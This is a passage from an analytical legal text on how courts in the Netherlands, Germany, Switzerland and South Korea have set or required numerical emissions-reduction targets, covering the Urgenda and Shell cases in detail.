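Governments began using the range almost at once. At the 2007 climate conference in Bali, they used a footnote to cite the page with the table. In Cancún in 2010, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that limits developed countries' emissions, recognised that reaching the lowest levels the IPCC had assessed would require those countries as a group to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020. In Durban and Doha, they changed this to "at least" 25 to 40 percent. None of these decisions was legally binding.

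The Dutch government adopted a 30 percent emissions reduction target in 2007. In October 2009 its environment minister told parliament that the cuts developed countries had offered fell short of the 25 to 40 percent needed to keep the 2°C goal within reach. Around 2011 the government replaced its target with the European Union's, which was 20 percent, or 30 if other countries made similar cuts. It never gave a scientific reason for the change, which counted against it in all three courts.

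### What the two sides agreed on

The Hague District Court said that it had no expertise of its own in the subject and would rely on the parties' submissions and the facts they agreed on. Those facts covered most of the case. The government accepted that human emissions were warming the planet, that warming above 2°C would be dangerous, and that developed countries had to cut emissions by 80 to 95 percent by 2050. By the time of the appeal, the two sides also agreed on a 49 percent cut by 2030. They disagreed about how much of the cut had to come by the end of 2020, and about whether a court could decide that.

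The Dutch judges worked mainly from published reports, with one hearing in 2015 and another in 2018, while Judges Lord and Thornburg had to choose between rival experts. The Dutch government could hardly dispute the IPCC's findings, since it belonged to the panel and based its own policy on them. A private company without those ties to the IPCC would have been freer to hire experts and contest the science.

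The parties still disagreed on some technical points. The government argued that the IPCC's fifth report, from 2013 and 2014, had superseded the range by describing several other routes to 2°C. The Hague Court of Appeal (2018) rejected this because 87 percent of the new scenarios assumed that people would later remove carbon dioxide from the air. Urgenda had submitted a report by European science academies that found only "limited realistic potential" in such technologies, and the government had not adequately rebutted it. The judges were probably right to be wary of these scenarios. But they went beyond relying on the IPCC's work and assessed it themselves, after hearing a serious case from only one side.

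The fifth report also estimated that 450 ppm gave a better than 66 percent chance of staying below 2°C, and that 500 ppm gave a better than even chance. If even odds had been good enough in 2007, 500 ppm should have been good enough in 2014, and rich countries might have needed a smaller cut. The District Court still preferred 450 ppm because the risks at 500 were much higher. That preference is sensible, but it is a decision about how much risk to accept, and the court presented it as a conclusion from the IPCC's reports. The choice between 450 and 500 ppm mattered less by 2018, because governments had agreed in Paris to aim for 1.5°C, which requires deeper cuts.

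### The gap in megatonnes

According to figures in the 2015 judgment, the Netherlands emitted the equivalent of about 224.5 million tonnes (megatonnes) of carbon dioxide in 1990. The judgment prints 224,468 megatonnes, but its per-person figures show that the unit should be kilotonnes.

A 25 percent cut leaves emissions of 168.4 megatonnes a year. The government expected its existing policies to cut emissions by 14 to 17 percent, leaving 186.3 to 193 megatonnes. The order therefore required a further cut of 18 to 25 megatonnes a year. The government estimated this further cut at 23.75 megatonnes, which it said was only 0.04 percent of global emissions.

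These sums depend on which figure one uses for 1990 emissions. The government's 2007 programme had equated a 30 percent cut with a ceiling of 150 megatonnes, which implies 1990 emissions of about 214 megatonnes. On that basis, a 25 percent cut leaves 161 megatonnes, almost 8 fewer than on the court's figures.

By the time of the appeal, the forecast cut had risen to 23 percent, within a range of 19 to 27. Most of the apparent progress came from a new way of counting emissions, which raised the estimate for 1990. In an invented example, a country believes that it emitted 200 megatonnes in 1990 and will emit 166 in 2020, a cut of 17 percent. A recount then raises the first figure to 220 and the second to 170. The cut is now 23 percent, although the country expects to emit 4 megatonnes more in 2020 than it had thought. The Energy Research Centre of the Netherlands said that the new forecast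 of 23 percent was worse for the climate than the old one of 17 percent.

The Dutch order didn't fix the 1990 emissions figure in tonnes or say who could revise it. The Dutch recount seems to have been honest, since even Urgenda accepted that the new method was closer to the IPCC's, but another defendant might find it easier to change the baseline than to cut emissions. California's prison cap had the same weakness because it rose with the prisons' design capacity.

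The Court of Appeal did not think 23 percent was close enough. The margin of error left a real chance that the cut would be well below 25 percent, and the judges considered that chance unacceptable when the possible harm was so grave.

### Why the court took the bottom of the range

The District Court held that cutting emissions by less than 25 percent would breach the government's duty of care, but it found too little reason to order a larger cut. The judges thought a higher figure would intrude on the wide discretion to which the government is entitled in climate policy. They reached this conclusion even though 30 percent had once been official policy and the government had told them that the Netherlands could still meet the EU's conditional 30 percent target. Urgenda did not appeal this part of the judgment, so the higher courts could not order a cut of more than 25 percent.

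The bottom of a range is easier to defend than the midpoint, which California's judges had chosen for their prison cap. Every result in the IPCC's range supports a cut of at least 25 percent, but only some support the midpoint of 32.5 percent. Because the Dutch judges took the lowest figure, they also didn't have to choose between the rules for sharing the burden among countries. Even the rule most lenient to rich countries required a 25 percent cut.

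However, 25 percent is the minimum only if the target is 450 ppm. For a 550 ppm target, the range starts at 10 percent. The District Court called 25 percent the "absolute minimum" according to the scientific standard, which makes the figure sound less dependent on the choice of target than it is.

The government also made the judges' task easier by not arguing that a 25 percent cut would be disproportionately expensive and by giving no detailed figures to show that waiting would be cheaper. If it had done so, the judges would have had to weigh competing economic forecasts. As in the Ducktown and California cases, the party that knew most about the subject did little to help the judges choose a number.

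### From negligence to human rights

The first judgment rested on negligence. Urgenda relied on a 1965 Dutch precedent about a man who fell through an open cellar hatch in a café. In that line of cases, judges consider how likely an accident is, how serious it would be, and how hard it would be to prevent. The District Court adapted these questions to climate change, much as Judge Bright had weighed probability against severity in the Lake Superior case. It held that Urgenda could not directly invoke the European Convention on Human Rights, because a foundation cannot suffer physical injury or interference with its private life. The court used the Convention only to help decide how careful the government had to be.

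The Court of Appeal disagreed about the Convention. The rule that had stopped the lower court governs only who may complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Dutch law lets a foundation sue on behalf of the country's residents, who, unlike the foundation, have lives and homes. Article 2 of the Convention protects the right to life and Article 8 protects private and family life, and both require a government to act against a known threat that is real and imminent. The judges found that climate change was such a threat and that the government was doing too little. They upheld the order on this ground and did not discuss negligence.

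The judges also checked whether the government's 2020 target was consistent with its later ones. The government had derived its 49 percent reduction target for 2030 from a straight line leading to 95 percent in 2050. When the judges asked what the same line implied for 2020, the government answered 28 percent. A line drawn through the two targets alone gives 26 percent. Both figures are above the 20 percent the government was defending. This was a good way for judges without scientific training to examine a technical policy, since it took only a question and some arithmetic.

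The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) also upheld the order. It reviewed the law and accepted the lower courts' findings of fact. It accepted that deciding each country's share of the cuts is in principle a matter for politics, and said that judges may set a minimum only in "clear-cut cases". It considered this case clear-cut because governments had repeatedly endorsed the 25 to 40 percent range at conferences. Judges interpreting the Convention may consider "common ground" among states, including non-binding agreements. The conference decisions therefore helped define what the right to life required of the Dutch government, although nobody could have enforced them directly.

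The figure stayed the same when the legal basis changed because neither negligence law nor the Convention contains a percentage. Under both, the judges had to decide whether the government had done enough, and both times they used the IPCC's range to decide. But the new basis made the order harder to challenge, because Dutch courts must apply the Convention even when it conflicts with a Dutch statute. TVA had won partly because Congress had given the job of setting limits to someone else, and that argument is much weaker against a treaty that ranks above legislation.

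### A group's target applied to one country

The IPCC's range was for developed countries as a group, so the government argued that it implied nothing about the Netherlands. This is a good objection, because a group can cut its emissions by 25 percent even if some members cut by only 15, as long as others make up the difference. The EU as a whole was on course for a cut of 26 to 27 percent without the extra Dutch effort.

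The judges replied that the climate treaties make each country responsible for its own share, and that the government had given no reason why the Dutch share should be below average. The Netherlands was richer per person than most of the group and had unusually high emissions per person. When the EU divided its own target, it gave the Netherlands one of the larger cuts. The government had also treated the range as a guide for its own policy when it adopted 30 percent. These facts make a Dutch share below 25 percent hard to justify, though they don't prove that it was exactly 25 percent. A court would find it much harder to derive a single company's target from a global figure, as the later case against Shell showed.

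The government also pointed out that the Netherlands produced only about 0.5 percent of global emissions. The Supreme Court answered that only a limited amount of carbon dioxide can still enter the atmosphere before warming passes 2°C, so every cut helps. It added that if a small share were a defence, nearly every country could use it.

A related argument is closer to Fuller's worry about polycentric problems. Large power stations and factories in the EU need a tradable permit for each tonne they emit, and the EU caps the total number of permits. If a Dutch power station closes, a German factory may buy its permits and emit the same amount. Dutch lawyers call this the "waterbed effect". The Court of Appeal rejected the argument because there were more permits than anyone needed, the EU had a mechanism for absorbing the surplus, and the government had not answered Urgenda's evidence on the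 point. That may well have been right for those years, but in a tighter market a national target could move emissions to other countries without reducing the total, and judges with authority over only one country could not prevent this.

### Science, policy and the power to order laws

The legal scholar Benoit Mayer has criticised the courts for presenting a policy choice as science. The IPCC's own notes support this criticism, since the range depends on a warming limit, a probability and a view of fairness. The criticism applies most to the District Court, which called the 25 to 40 percent path "scientifically proven". The Supreme Court's reasoning is easier to defend because it relied on agreement among governments as well as scientists, and governments are entitled to make such choices.

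But those governments had deliberately kept their decisions non-binding, as the Supreme Court acknowledged. Diplomats might become more cautious about endorsing ambitious figures if they expect judges to enforce them later. However, besides signing a resolution in Cancún, the Dutch government had told its own parliament that cuts of this size were necessary, then abandoned its target without explaining what had changed. It seems fair for a court to hold a government to its own assessment of a danger until it offers a better one.

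The last objection, discussed by the constitutional lawyer Leonard Besselink, is that Dutch courts may not order parliament to pass laws. The government argued that it could not cut emissions by 25 percent without new legislation, and that the order therefore amounted to a command to legislate. The Supreme Court replied that the ban covers only orders to pass a law with particular contents. The judges had set a goal, which the government could meet by closing coal plants, taxing fuel or taking many other measures. California's judges had left the state a similar choice.

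The reply is partly right, but a number limits the choice of policies even if it doesn't dictate one. The deadline was one year after the final ruling, so the government could not rely on measures that take a decade to work. The government caused much of that time pressure itself, since the order had been in force since 2015. Courts in some other countries have avoided this problem by finding a climate plan inadequate and leaving the government to set the figure.

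### The 2020 result and the Belgian order

The Dutch order had no interim targets, no penalty for missing the deadline, and nobody to supervise compliance. Even so, the country barely met it. An early official estimate put the 2020 cut slightly below 25 percent, and a later one put it slightly above. The pandemic reduced traffic that year, but the winter was also mild and power stations burned much less coal. The margin was so small that the country would probably have missed the target without the pandemic. Emissions rose again in 2021.

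The order still had some effect. The government closed a large coal-fired power station in Amsterdam at the end of 2019, years earlier than planned, partly to comply. It is hard to say how many of the other cuts would have happened anyway.

In November 2023 the Brussels Court of Appeal also set a figure, ordering Belgium's federal government, Flanders and the Brussels region to do their part in cutting the country's emissions to at least 55 percent below the 1990 level by 2030. A lower court had found in 2021 that Belgium's governments were doing too little, but had declined to set a target. The EU had already adopted 55 percent as its collective goal for 2030, so the Belgian judges, like the Dutch ones, applied a group's target to one of its members. They left the governments to agree how to divide the cut among themselves, which Belgian politicians had long found difficult. Flanders has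 challenged the ruling in the Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest court for civil cases, which reviews questions of law.

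## The 45 percent target for Shell and its reversal

In May 2021 the District Court in The Hague, which had ruled for Urgenda six years earlier, ordered the oil company Shell to cut the carbon dioxide emissions linked to its business by a net 45 percent from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The judges took the figure from global pathways for reducing emissions. In November 2024 an appeals court agreed that Shell had a duty to cut emissions but overturned the order because it could not determine what percentage applied to a single oil and gas company.

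The environmental group Milieudefensie (Friends of the Earth Netherlands) sued Shell in 2019, together with six other organisations and more than 17,000 individuals. According to The Hague District Court's *Royal Dutch Shell must reduce CO2 emissions* (2021), they asked for a 45 percent cut or, failing that, 35 or 25 percent.

### Shell's emissions and its customers'

Companies usually sort their emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 is what a company's own installations release, and scope 2 comes from generating the electricity, steam and heat it buys. Scope 3 is everything else in its supply chain, including what customers release when they use its products. When a haulage firm burns Shell diesel, the exhaust counts as scope 1 for the firm and scope 3 for Shell.

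The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) gave these figures for Shell, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent:

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 70 | 50 |
| Scope 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Scope 3 | 1,551 | 1,147 |
| Total | 1,631 | 1,204 |

Shell's total emissions in 2019 were about seven times what the Netherlands emitted in 1990. A 45 percent cut would leave about 897 million tonnes. Eliminating scope 1 and 2 emissions would have reduced the total by only 5 percent, so nearly all of the cut had to come from fuel that other people burn.

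The District Court recognised that Shell has less control over its suppliers and customers than over its own group. Shell had to achieve the cut in its own group's emissions, but for suppliers and customers it had only a "significant best-efforts obligation", which meant using its influence, for example by changing the mix of energy it sold. If their emissions had fallen by less than 45 percent, a court would therefore have had to decide whether Shell had tried hard enough.

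### From a global pathway to one company

The 45 percent figure came from a 2018 IPCC special report. In pathways that keep warming to about 1.5°C, net global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030. In the middle half of these pathways, the reductions range from 40 to 60 percent. The District Court noted that a 45 percent cut gives a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C and an 85 percent chance of staying below 2°C.

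Shell objected that these pathways don't specify what a single company must do, and the judges agreed. They therefore relied on a University of Oxford survey of net-zero targets, which had found broad agreement that every company should work towards net zero by 2050 and that those with more capacity should move faster. It also found that nobody had settled how to turn such principles into targets for particular companies. The judges concluded that Shell had to do its part, which they set at the world average. They explained at length why Shell had to act, but gave much less reason for choosing 45 percent over 35 or 55.

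The judges also moved the starting year from 2010 to 2019. If a company emitted 100 units in 2010 and 110 in 2019, a 45 percent cut leaves 55 units when measured from 2010 and 60.5 when measured from 2019. Shell's emissions had also risen between those years, so the judges thought the later year favoured Shell. World emissions had risen too, and the IPCC's 2022 report put the global cut needed from 2019 at 48 percent.

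When the judges asked how burdensome the target would be, Shell gave no details. The court held that the danger to Dutch residents outweighed Shell's commercial interests. Shell fought the appeal much harder, and its exhibit numbers eventually reached 289.

### What the appeals court accepted

The Court of Appeal first considered whether Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions. Dutch law forbids conduct that breaks unwritten standards of proper care. Human rights bind governments rather than companies, but Dutch judges use them to interpret these standards. The court also relied on non-binding United Nations and OECD guidelines for business, which Shell had endorsed. It concluded that companies that contribute significantly to climate change, and can help to limit it, must reduce their emissions even where no statute requires it, and it expected more of Shell than of most companies.

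Shell argued that only legislators could weigh the interests involved. The foundation Milieu en Mens, which joined the case on Shell's side, added that elected governments could protect ordinary people's access to affordable energy. The European Union had passed many climate laws since 2021, and none set a percentage for an individual company. But the judges found no sign that legislators had meant these laws to be exhaustive, so a further duty remained possible. Judge Wilkinson had taken nearly the opposite approach to the Clean Air Act in the TVA case.

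The court then considered Shell's scope 1 and 2 emissions separately. A Dutch court can order a party to prevent a future breach only if the breach is likely. Shell already planned to halve these emissions between 2016 and 2030, and both sides accepted that this was equivalent to a 48 percent cut from 2019. By the end of 2023, it had cut them by 31 percent. Milieudefensie pointed out that Shell had weakened its climate targets before. In 2024, for example, it abandoned a goal of cutting its emissions per unit of energy by 45 percent by 2035. The judges replied that this did not make Shell likely to miss the target for its own emissions.

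That was a fair reading of the figures. But a court can most easily take a number from a defendant's own plans when the defendant is keeping to them, which is when an order is least necessary. Shell's target helped Shell because the company was on course to meet it, whereas the Dutch government's old 30 percent target had helped Urgenda because the government dropped it without a good explanation.

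### A world average and a company's share

The rest of the case was about scope 3. The Court of Appeal accepted that the world had to cut emissions by a net 45 percent, but stressed that this is an average. Some countries and industries must cut more and others less.

The judges gave an example in which Shell sells gas to a company that used to burn coal. If the coal released 100 units of carbon dioxide and the gas releases 60, the world's emissions fall by 40 units, but Shell's scope 3 emissions rise by 60 because Shell sells no coal. A 45 percent limit on Shell would discourage that sale.

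Industries also differ in how quickly they can change. In a 2023 report by the International Energy Agency, global emissions fall between 2022 and 2030 by almost half in electricity, about 40 percent in buildings, 25 percent in transport and 20 percent in industry. Shell said that transport accounted for half of its scope 3 emissions and buildings for a quarter. These rates would imply a cut for Shell of 27.5 percent if the remaining quarter came from industry, or about 35 percent if it came from electricity. The court did not make this calculation, and global rates are only a rough guide to Shell's customers, but the result suggests that 45 percent was too high an estimate of Shell's proportionate share.

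Milieudefensie replied that nobody had divided the global target among companies, so the obvious course was to apply 45 percent to all of them. If everyone cut by 45 percent, the total would fall by 45 percent, but many other divisions would achieve the same total, and many of those would cost less or treat poor countries better. Milieudefensie itself thought fairness might require Shell to cut by more than the average.

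The court faced the difficulty Fuller described, because each company's proper share depends on everyone else's and only Shell was before it. The Dutch government had faced a similar argument in Urgenda's case and lost, partly because it never explained why its share should be below average. Shell did explain, and Milieudefensie did not dispute that Shell's products and customers differed from the world's.

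Accepting such explanations too readily is risky, because almost any company can show that it is unusual in some way. If that is enough to exempt it from the global average, a global target will bind almost no one. The appeals court tried to avoid this by looking for a figure specific to oil and gas.

### The experts' figures for oil and gas

The parties gave the court several estimates of how far oil and gas had to fall by 2030. Milieudefensie relied on reports by the IPCC and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Shell cited the expected effect of the EU's climate laws, and the judges also considered two reports by the IEA.

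| Estimate | Oil | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2021 | 35% | 18% |
| IEA, 2023 | 28% | 23% |
| UNEP, 2021, as calculated by Milieudefensie | 36% | 28% |
| IPCC low-demand scenario, as read by Milieudefensie | 47% | 47% |
| EU climate laws, cited by Shell | 12% | 18% |

UNEP had given annual declines of 4 percent for oil and 3 percent for gas, which compound to the totals in the table over the eleven years from 2019 to 2030.

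The two sides' experts disagreed even more widely. The Tyndall Centre, a British climate research group, calculated in a report that the richest producing countries had to cut oil and gas output by 74 percent by 2030 and the poorest by 14 percent. A. Hawkes, an expert hired by Shell, gave the lowest figures. Milieudefensie converted the experts' estimates to a 2019 starting point and got ranges of 28.5 to 51.7 percent for oil and 30.1 to 50.5 percent for gas. Shell disputed the conversion.

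The Court of Appeal decided that it could not base an order on these figures. Some measured companies' production of oil and gas and others measured emissions from burning it, so they were hard to compare. The experts had criticised one another's methods, and both sides doubted the computer models behind many of the numbers. The judges considered adopting the IEA's estimate, since it came from neither party's experts. They declined because the IEA had never meant it to bind a particular company and had already revised it.

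The revision is a weaker reason than it looks, because the oil and gas estimates moved in opposite directions. For a company whose emissions came half from oil and half from gas, the 2021 estimates average 26.5 percent and the 2023 estimates 25.5 percent, so the changes nearly cancel out if both reports count from the same year. A court could also have let the parties return to court if the estimate changed, as the U.S. Supreme Court did for the Ducktown smelter.

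A more serious problem is that the IEA's figure describes one possible global path to net zero, not who should bear the burden. The gap between the Tyndall Centre's 74 and 14 percent comes largely from a judgment about how much faster rich countries should move, and better energy data would not remove it. Governments had endorsed the range used in Urgenda's case, but no comparable agreement existed for oil companies.

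Milieudefensie also invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty about a danger does not excuse inaction. The judges answered that the danger was undisputed and that the uncertainty was about which standard applied to Shell. They would not resolve that uncertainty against a private company.

The judges could still have tried taking the bottom of the range, as the Urgenda courts did. Every figure in Milieudefensie's converted ranges was above 25 percent, the lowest cut it had asked for. But Shell contested those ranges, and several of the other estimates were below 25 percent. Such an order might also have changed very little, because Shell's total emissions in 2023 were already 26 percent below their 2019 level. Emissions from fuel that Shell both produced and sold fell by 43 percent over those years, and the court said the fall was so steep because Shell had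 sold production assets. If the buyers keep producing from those assets, the emissions have only moved to other companies' accounts.

### Who would sell the fuel instead?

The same weakness gave the court another reason to reject any scope 3 percentage. Shell resells a lot of oil and gas that other companies produce. In 2023, customers released 559 million tonnes of emissions by burning this fuel, and 319 million by burning fuel that Shell had produced. Shell needed to cut another 307 million tonnes from its 2023 total to meet the 45 percent target, and it could have done so by giving up a little over half of its resales. The producers could then have sold the same fuel through another trader.

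Shell's economic expert, Richard Druce of the consultancy NERA, compared this to the collapse of Enron, a large energy trader that went bankrupt in 2001. He found that the bankruptcy affected the oil market for only a few months, which suggests that rivals quickly took over its business. Milieudefensie replied that Shell would be harder to replace, because it owns tankers, refineries and storage terminals and lends money to producers. It calculated that Shell earned about $86 on each barrel it traded in 2022, while Enron had earned about $1. The judges pointed out that the $86 also had to cover Shell's costs of finding and producing oil. They added that Shell could give up some sales and still charge whoever replaced it for the use of its ships and other services.

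Milieudefensie's experts, Erickson and Green, cited research on the effects of the United States ending new licences to extract fossil fuels. For each unit of lost American production, world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 units, so other producers would replace 40 to 80 percent of it. The District Court had used a similar estimate for oil to reject Shell's substitution argument. The Court of Appeal accepted that limiting production might reduce emissions, but thought the market could absorb a limit on one company's sales much more easily than one on a whole country's output.

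That distinction seems right. One bankruptcy is weak evidence of how the market would respond if Shell had to sell less, but Milieudefensie had to show that the order would help, and it had no study of a sales limit on a single company.

The order was open to this objection because the District Court had left Shell free to choose how to comply. The judges in California and in Urgenda's case had done the same. But a government has less room to exploit that freedom, since a country's total includes fuel burned on its territory no matter who sells it. Milieudefensie asked the Court of Appeal to rule that Shell could not comply by selling assets, but the judges refused to consider the request because Milieudefensie had not filed an appeal of its own.

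### A duty without a number

Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. At the hearing on May 22, 2026, its lawyer Roger Cox argued that the Court of Appeal had changed its method halfway through, using a broad standard to find that Shell had a duty but looking only for scientific consensus when deciding what the duty required. According to Milieudefensie (2026), he called these "two sides of the same normative coin". The group's spokesperson, Winnie Oussoren, said Shell's obligations were too open-ended without a concrete target.

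Shell told the court that lawmakers should set any limits on a company, according to Insurance Journal (2026). AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Shell also called a binding target ineffective and counter-productive. In Shell's *Climate Case* (2026), the head of its Dutch business says that progress will come through policy, innovation and collaboration rather than court orders against individual companies. On this view, only a legislature could set the number for a duty like Shell's.

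Cox is right that judges often decide how much care someone must take without waiting for scientists to agree. In the café case behind Dutch negligence law, the court did not need a scientific consensus to rule on a cellar hatch. But a court in such a case can judge an accident that has already happened, or require an obvious precaution such as a barrier. Setting a percentage for 2030 requires much more precision, because the court must decide how much would be enough, which is harder than finding that a company is doing too little.

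Milieudefensie had also asked for a ruling of that looser kind, a declaration that Shell must cut its emissions in line with the Paris Agreement. The District Court thought this unnecessary once it had ordered 45 percent, and the Court of Appeal considered only the percentages. After the Court of Appeal overturned the 45 percent order, Shell still had a duty to limit its emissions, but no court order required a specific cut. Even if Cox persuades the Supreme Court on the choice of standard, he probably also has to persuade it to reject the finding that a scope 3 target would be ineffective, since the Court of Appeal treated that as a separate reason to dismiss the claim.

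Both sides filed their last written arguments on July 17, 2026, according to Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026). The court's Advocate General then issues an independent opinion, which the judges need not follow. According to Milieudefensie's *Shell’s contradictions and our response*, the opinion is expected at the end of 2026 and the judgment in the first half of 2027. Chambers and Partners' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) allows for an opinion as late as March 2027 and a judgment as late as September. A new target would then leave Shell less than four years to comply, and even less if the Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court.

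In 2026 Germany's highest civil court ruled on climate suits against the carmakers BMW and Mercedes-Benz. Chambers and Partners report that the court did not accept that courts should define companies' duties to cut emissions.

In April 2026 Milieudefensie announced another case against Shell, to stop it from developing new oil and gas resources. The law firm Loyens & Loeff, in *Background of the Shell litigation*, sees this as part of a wider move from demanding outcomes to demanding specific conduct. A ban on new fields would not require judges to set a percentage, and it would limit production rather than resale. The Court of Appeal had also said that Shell's planned investments in new fields might conflict with the company's duty, though it did not have to decide the question. Shell calls the new claim unrealistic and says it ignores the continuing need for oil and gas. The judges will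 still have to consider how much of the lost production other producers would replace, and the American estimates suggest that they could replace most of it.

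## Courts that made governments set or meet their own number

The appeals court left Shell with a duty to cut emissions but no figure to meet. When the defendant is a government, a court can instead rule that the law must contain a number and leave the legislature to choose it. Courts in Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands have done this since 2021, as has the European Court of Human Rights. In Urgenda's case, however, the judges set the percentage themselves.

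### Germany's missing targets after 2030

Germany's Climate Change Act of 2019 required the country to cut emissions by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, and set yearly limits for each sector until then. For later years, it required only that the government set further limits in 2025. In *Neubauer*, several groups of complainants, many of them young, argued before the Federal Constitutional Court that this was too little.

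The argument depended on a carbon budget, which is the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen temperature. Because the gas accumulates in the air, total emissions matter more than emissions in any one year. Two countries can both reach a 55 percent cut in 2030, but the one that waits until 2029 to start will have emitted far more.

The German Advisory Council on the Environment had calculated that Germany could emit 6.7 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards. It took the IPCC's global budget for a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 1.75°C and gave Germany a share based on its 1.1 percent of the world's population. The Act's limits up to 2030 added up to about 7 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases, of which roughly 88 percent, or 6.2 gigatonnes, would be carbon dioxide. That would leave Germany about half a gigatonne, enough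 for one more year at most.

In its full order, the Federal Constitutional Court called the council's method sound but would not use its estimate of Germany's remaining budget, 6.7 gigatonnes, as an exact benchmark. The IPCC had put the global budget for 1.5°C at 420 gigatonnes from 2018, but uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could raise or lower that by 400. Germany's share of those 400 gigatonnes, at 1.1 percent by population, is 4.4 gigatonnes, or two-thirds of its whole budget. The court also found that the constitution did not require dividing the global budget by population. The judges let the 55 percent target stand because the Act's limits would nearly exhaust Germany's budget but not exceed it.

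Germany's Federal Constitutional Court objected that the Federal Climate Change Act did not set out emissions targets after 2030 in enough detail. *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) explains that almost everything people do still causes emissions, so if Germany used up most of its emissions budget by 2030, it would have to restrict people's freedom drastically afterwards. The court gave the legislature until December 31, 2022, to specify in more detail how the targets would continue.

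This reasoning requires much less precision than setting a limit does. Even if Germany's budget were 4.4 gigatonnes larger than the council thought, the Act would have let the country use more than half of it by 2030. The judges could therefore be confident that later generations faced a heavy burden without knowing its exact size.

Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65 percent, added yearly targets leading to 88 percent in 2040, and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The higher 2030 target went beyond the court's order. The ruling was probably not the only cause, because the European Union was tightening its own target and Germany had an election that September. On the day of the ruling, the environment minister expected the new EU target to speed up the move away from fossil fuels, according to the Bundesumweltministerium's *Minister Schulze* (2021).

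### A carbon budget for Switzerland

The European Court of Human Rights made a similar demand in a case brought by four older Swiss women and an association, the KlimaSeniorinnen ("senior women for the climate"). In April 2024 it held by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, according to the court's *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024). Only the association won on this point, because the four women did not meet the court's especially strict test for individual victims of climate change.

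The judges found "critical gaps" in Swiss law. One was the lack of any quantified national limit on emissions, "through a carbon budget or otherwise" (International IDEA, *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*). The court wanted each country to set a date for carbon neutrality and a budget, or an equivalent figure, for the years until then. A date alone would not be enough, for the same reason that a percentage for 2030 was not enough in Germany.

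Switzerland had argued that no accepted method existed for dividing the global budget among countries. The judges did not accept this as an excuse for having no figure, and pointed out that the German court had rejected the same argument. But they did not state the size of the Swiss budget themselves. They gave governments less freedom over whether to pursue the goal than over how to reach it, and left Switzerland to choose its measures. There was also a practical reason not to state a figure, since the court's rulings guide 46 countries and a formula for Switzerland's share would have implied a share for each of the others, none of which was a defendant.

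The ruling set no deadline. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member governments' foreign ministers or their deputies, supervises compliance. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared in response that the country was already doing enough, and the government criticised the judgment in August 2024. The government later sent the committee an estimate of Switzerland's planned emissions as a share of the remaining global budget, and then a correction. The KlimaSeniorinnen list both documents on their website.

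A government can report its total planned emissions without asking whether they are too high, however, so such an estimate does not set a limit. The association's lawyers argued in *Rule 9 submission KlimaSeniorinnen* (2025) that Switzerland still had no timeline based on a fair budget for 1.5°C, which they called the "substantive heart" of a state's duty. The legal scholar Johannes Reich treats the duty as mainly procedural (Reich, in *Human rights as procedural due process in climate mitigation policies*), which would let Switzerland comply by adopting and explaining a budget, even a generous one. If the lawyers are right, an overly generous budget would itself violate the duty, and someone would have to decide how much is too much. The committee found the Swiss response insufficient and asked for another report in 2026, according to International IDEA.

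### Deadlines in South Korea and the Netherlands

South Korea's climate law had the same gap as Germany's. Article 8(1) required emissions to fall at least 35 percent from 2018 levels by 2030, but the law set no figure for 2031 to 2049. The case had 255 plaintiffs, many of them children or teenagers when they sued (JURIST, *South Korea’s Constitutional Court mandates concrete carbon-reduction targets through 2049*). In August 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled that the lack of targets for those years violated the state's duty to protect fundamental rights (HURIGHTS OSAKA, 2024). The judges accepted the 2030 target.

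South Korea's Constitutional Court gave the legislature until February 28, 2026, to amend the article and kept it in force in the meantime. Striking it down at once would have removed the 2030 target too. International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)* still listed the case as "in progress" on April 28, 2026.

The Dutch case concerned Bonaire, a Caribbean island of about 26,000 people that is part of the Netherlands. Greenpeace sued on their behalf, and on January 28, 2026, the Hague District Court found that the state had violated their right to private and family life and had discriminated against them by planning for their protection later and less systematically than for people in Europe. The Hague District Court's *Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change* lists what was missing from Dutch law and policy:

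- The Climate Act had no binding target for 2030. It said only that ministers would "strive" for a 55 percent cut from 1990 levels.
- The government had no concrete plans for 2030 to 2050.
- It had not said how much the country would still emit, or how that amount related to the 1.5°C goal.

The Dutch court ordered the state to pass a law within 18 months setting binding emission targets for the whole economy, with interim targets up to 2050, and to disclose its remaining emission allowance. It did so "without prescribing specific figures", according to Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026). The state must also have an adaptation plan for Bonaire that it can carry out by 2030.

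The government announced an appeal in April. In the Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei's *Kabinetsaanpak Klimaatbeleid* (2026), the climate minister questioned whether decisions at UN climate conferences can create the obligations the court found. She also objected to including international aviation and shipping, which UN agencies regulate, and asked the Court of Appeal to suspend the order to set targets until it decided the case.

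On November 24, 2026, the Court of Appeal mostly refused the state's request to pause the Bonaire climate ruling. The state must still legislate by July 28, 2027 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*), but it may leave out emissions from aviation and shipping. Greenpeace had deliberately made no claim about those emissions, according to Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026), so the lower court should not have covered them. The trial judges had left the size of the targets to parliament but had decided which emissions to count without hearing argument from either side. The main appeal is still pending.

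### The nitrogen target already in Dutch law

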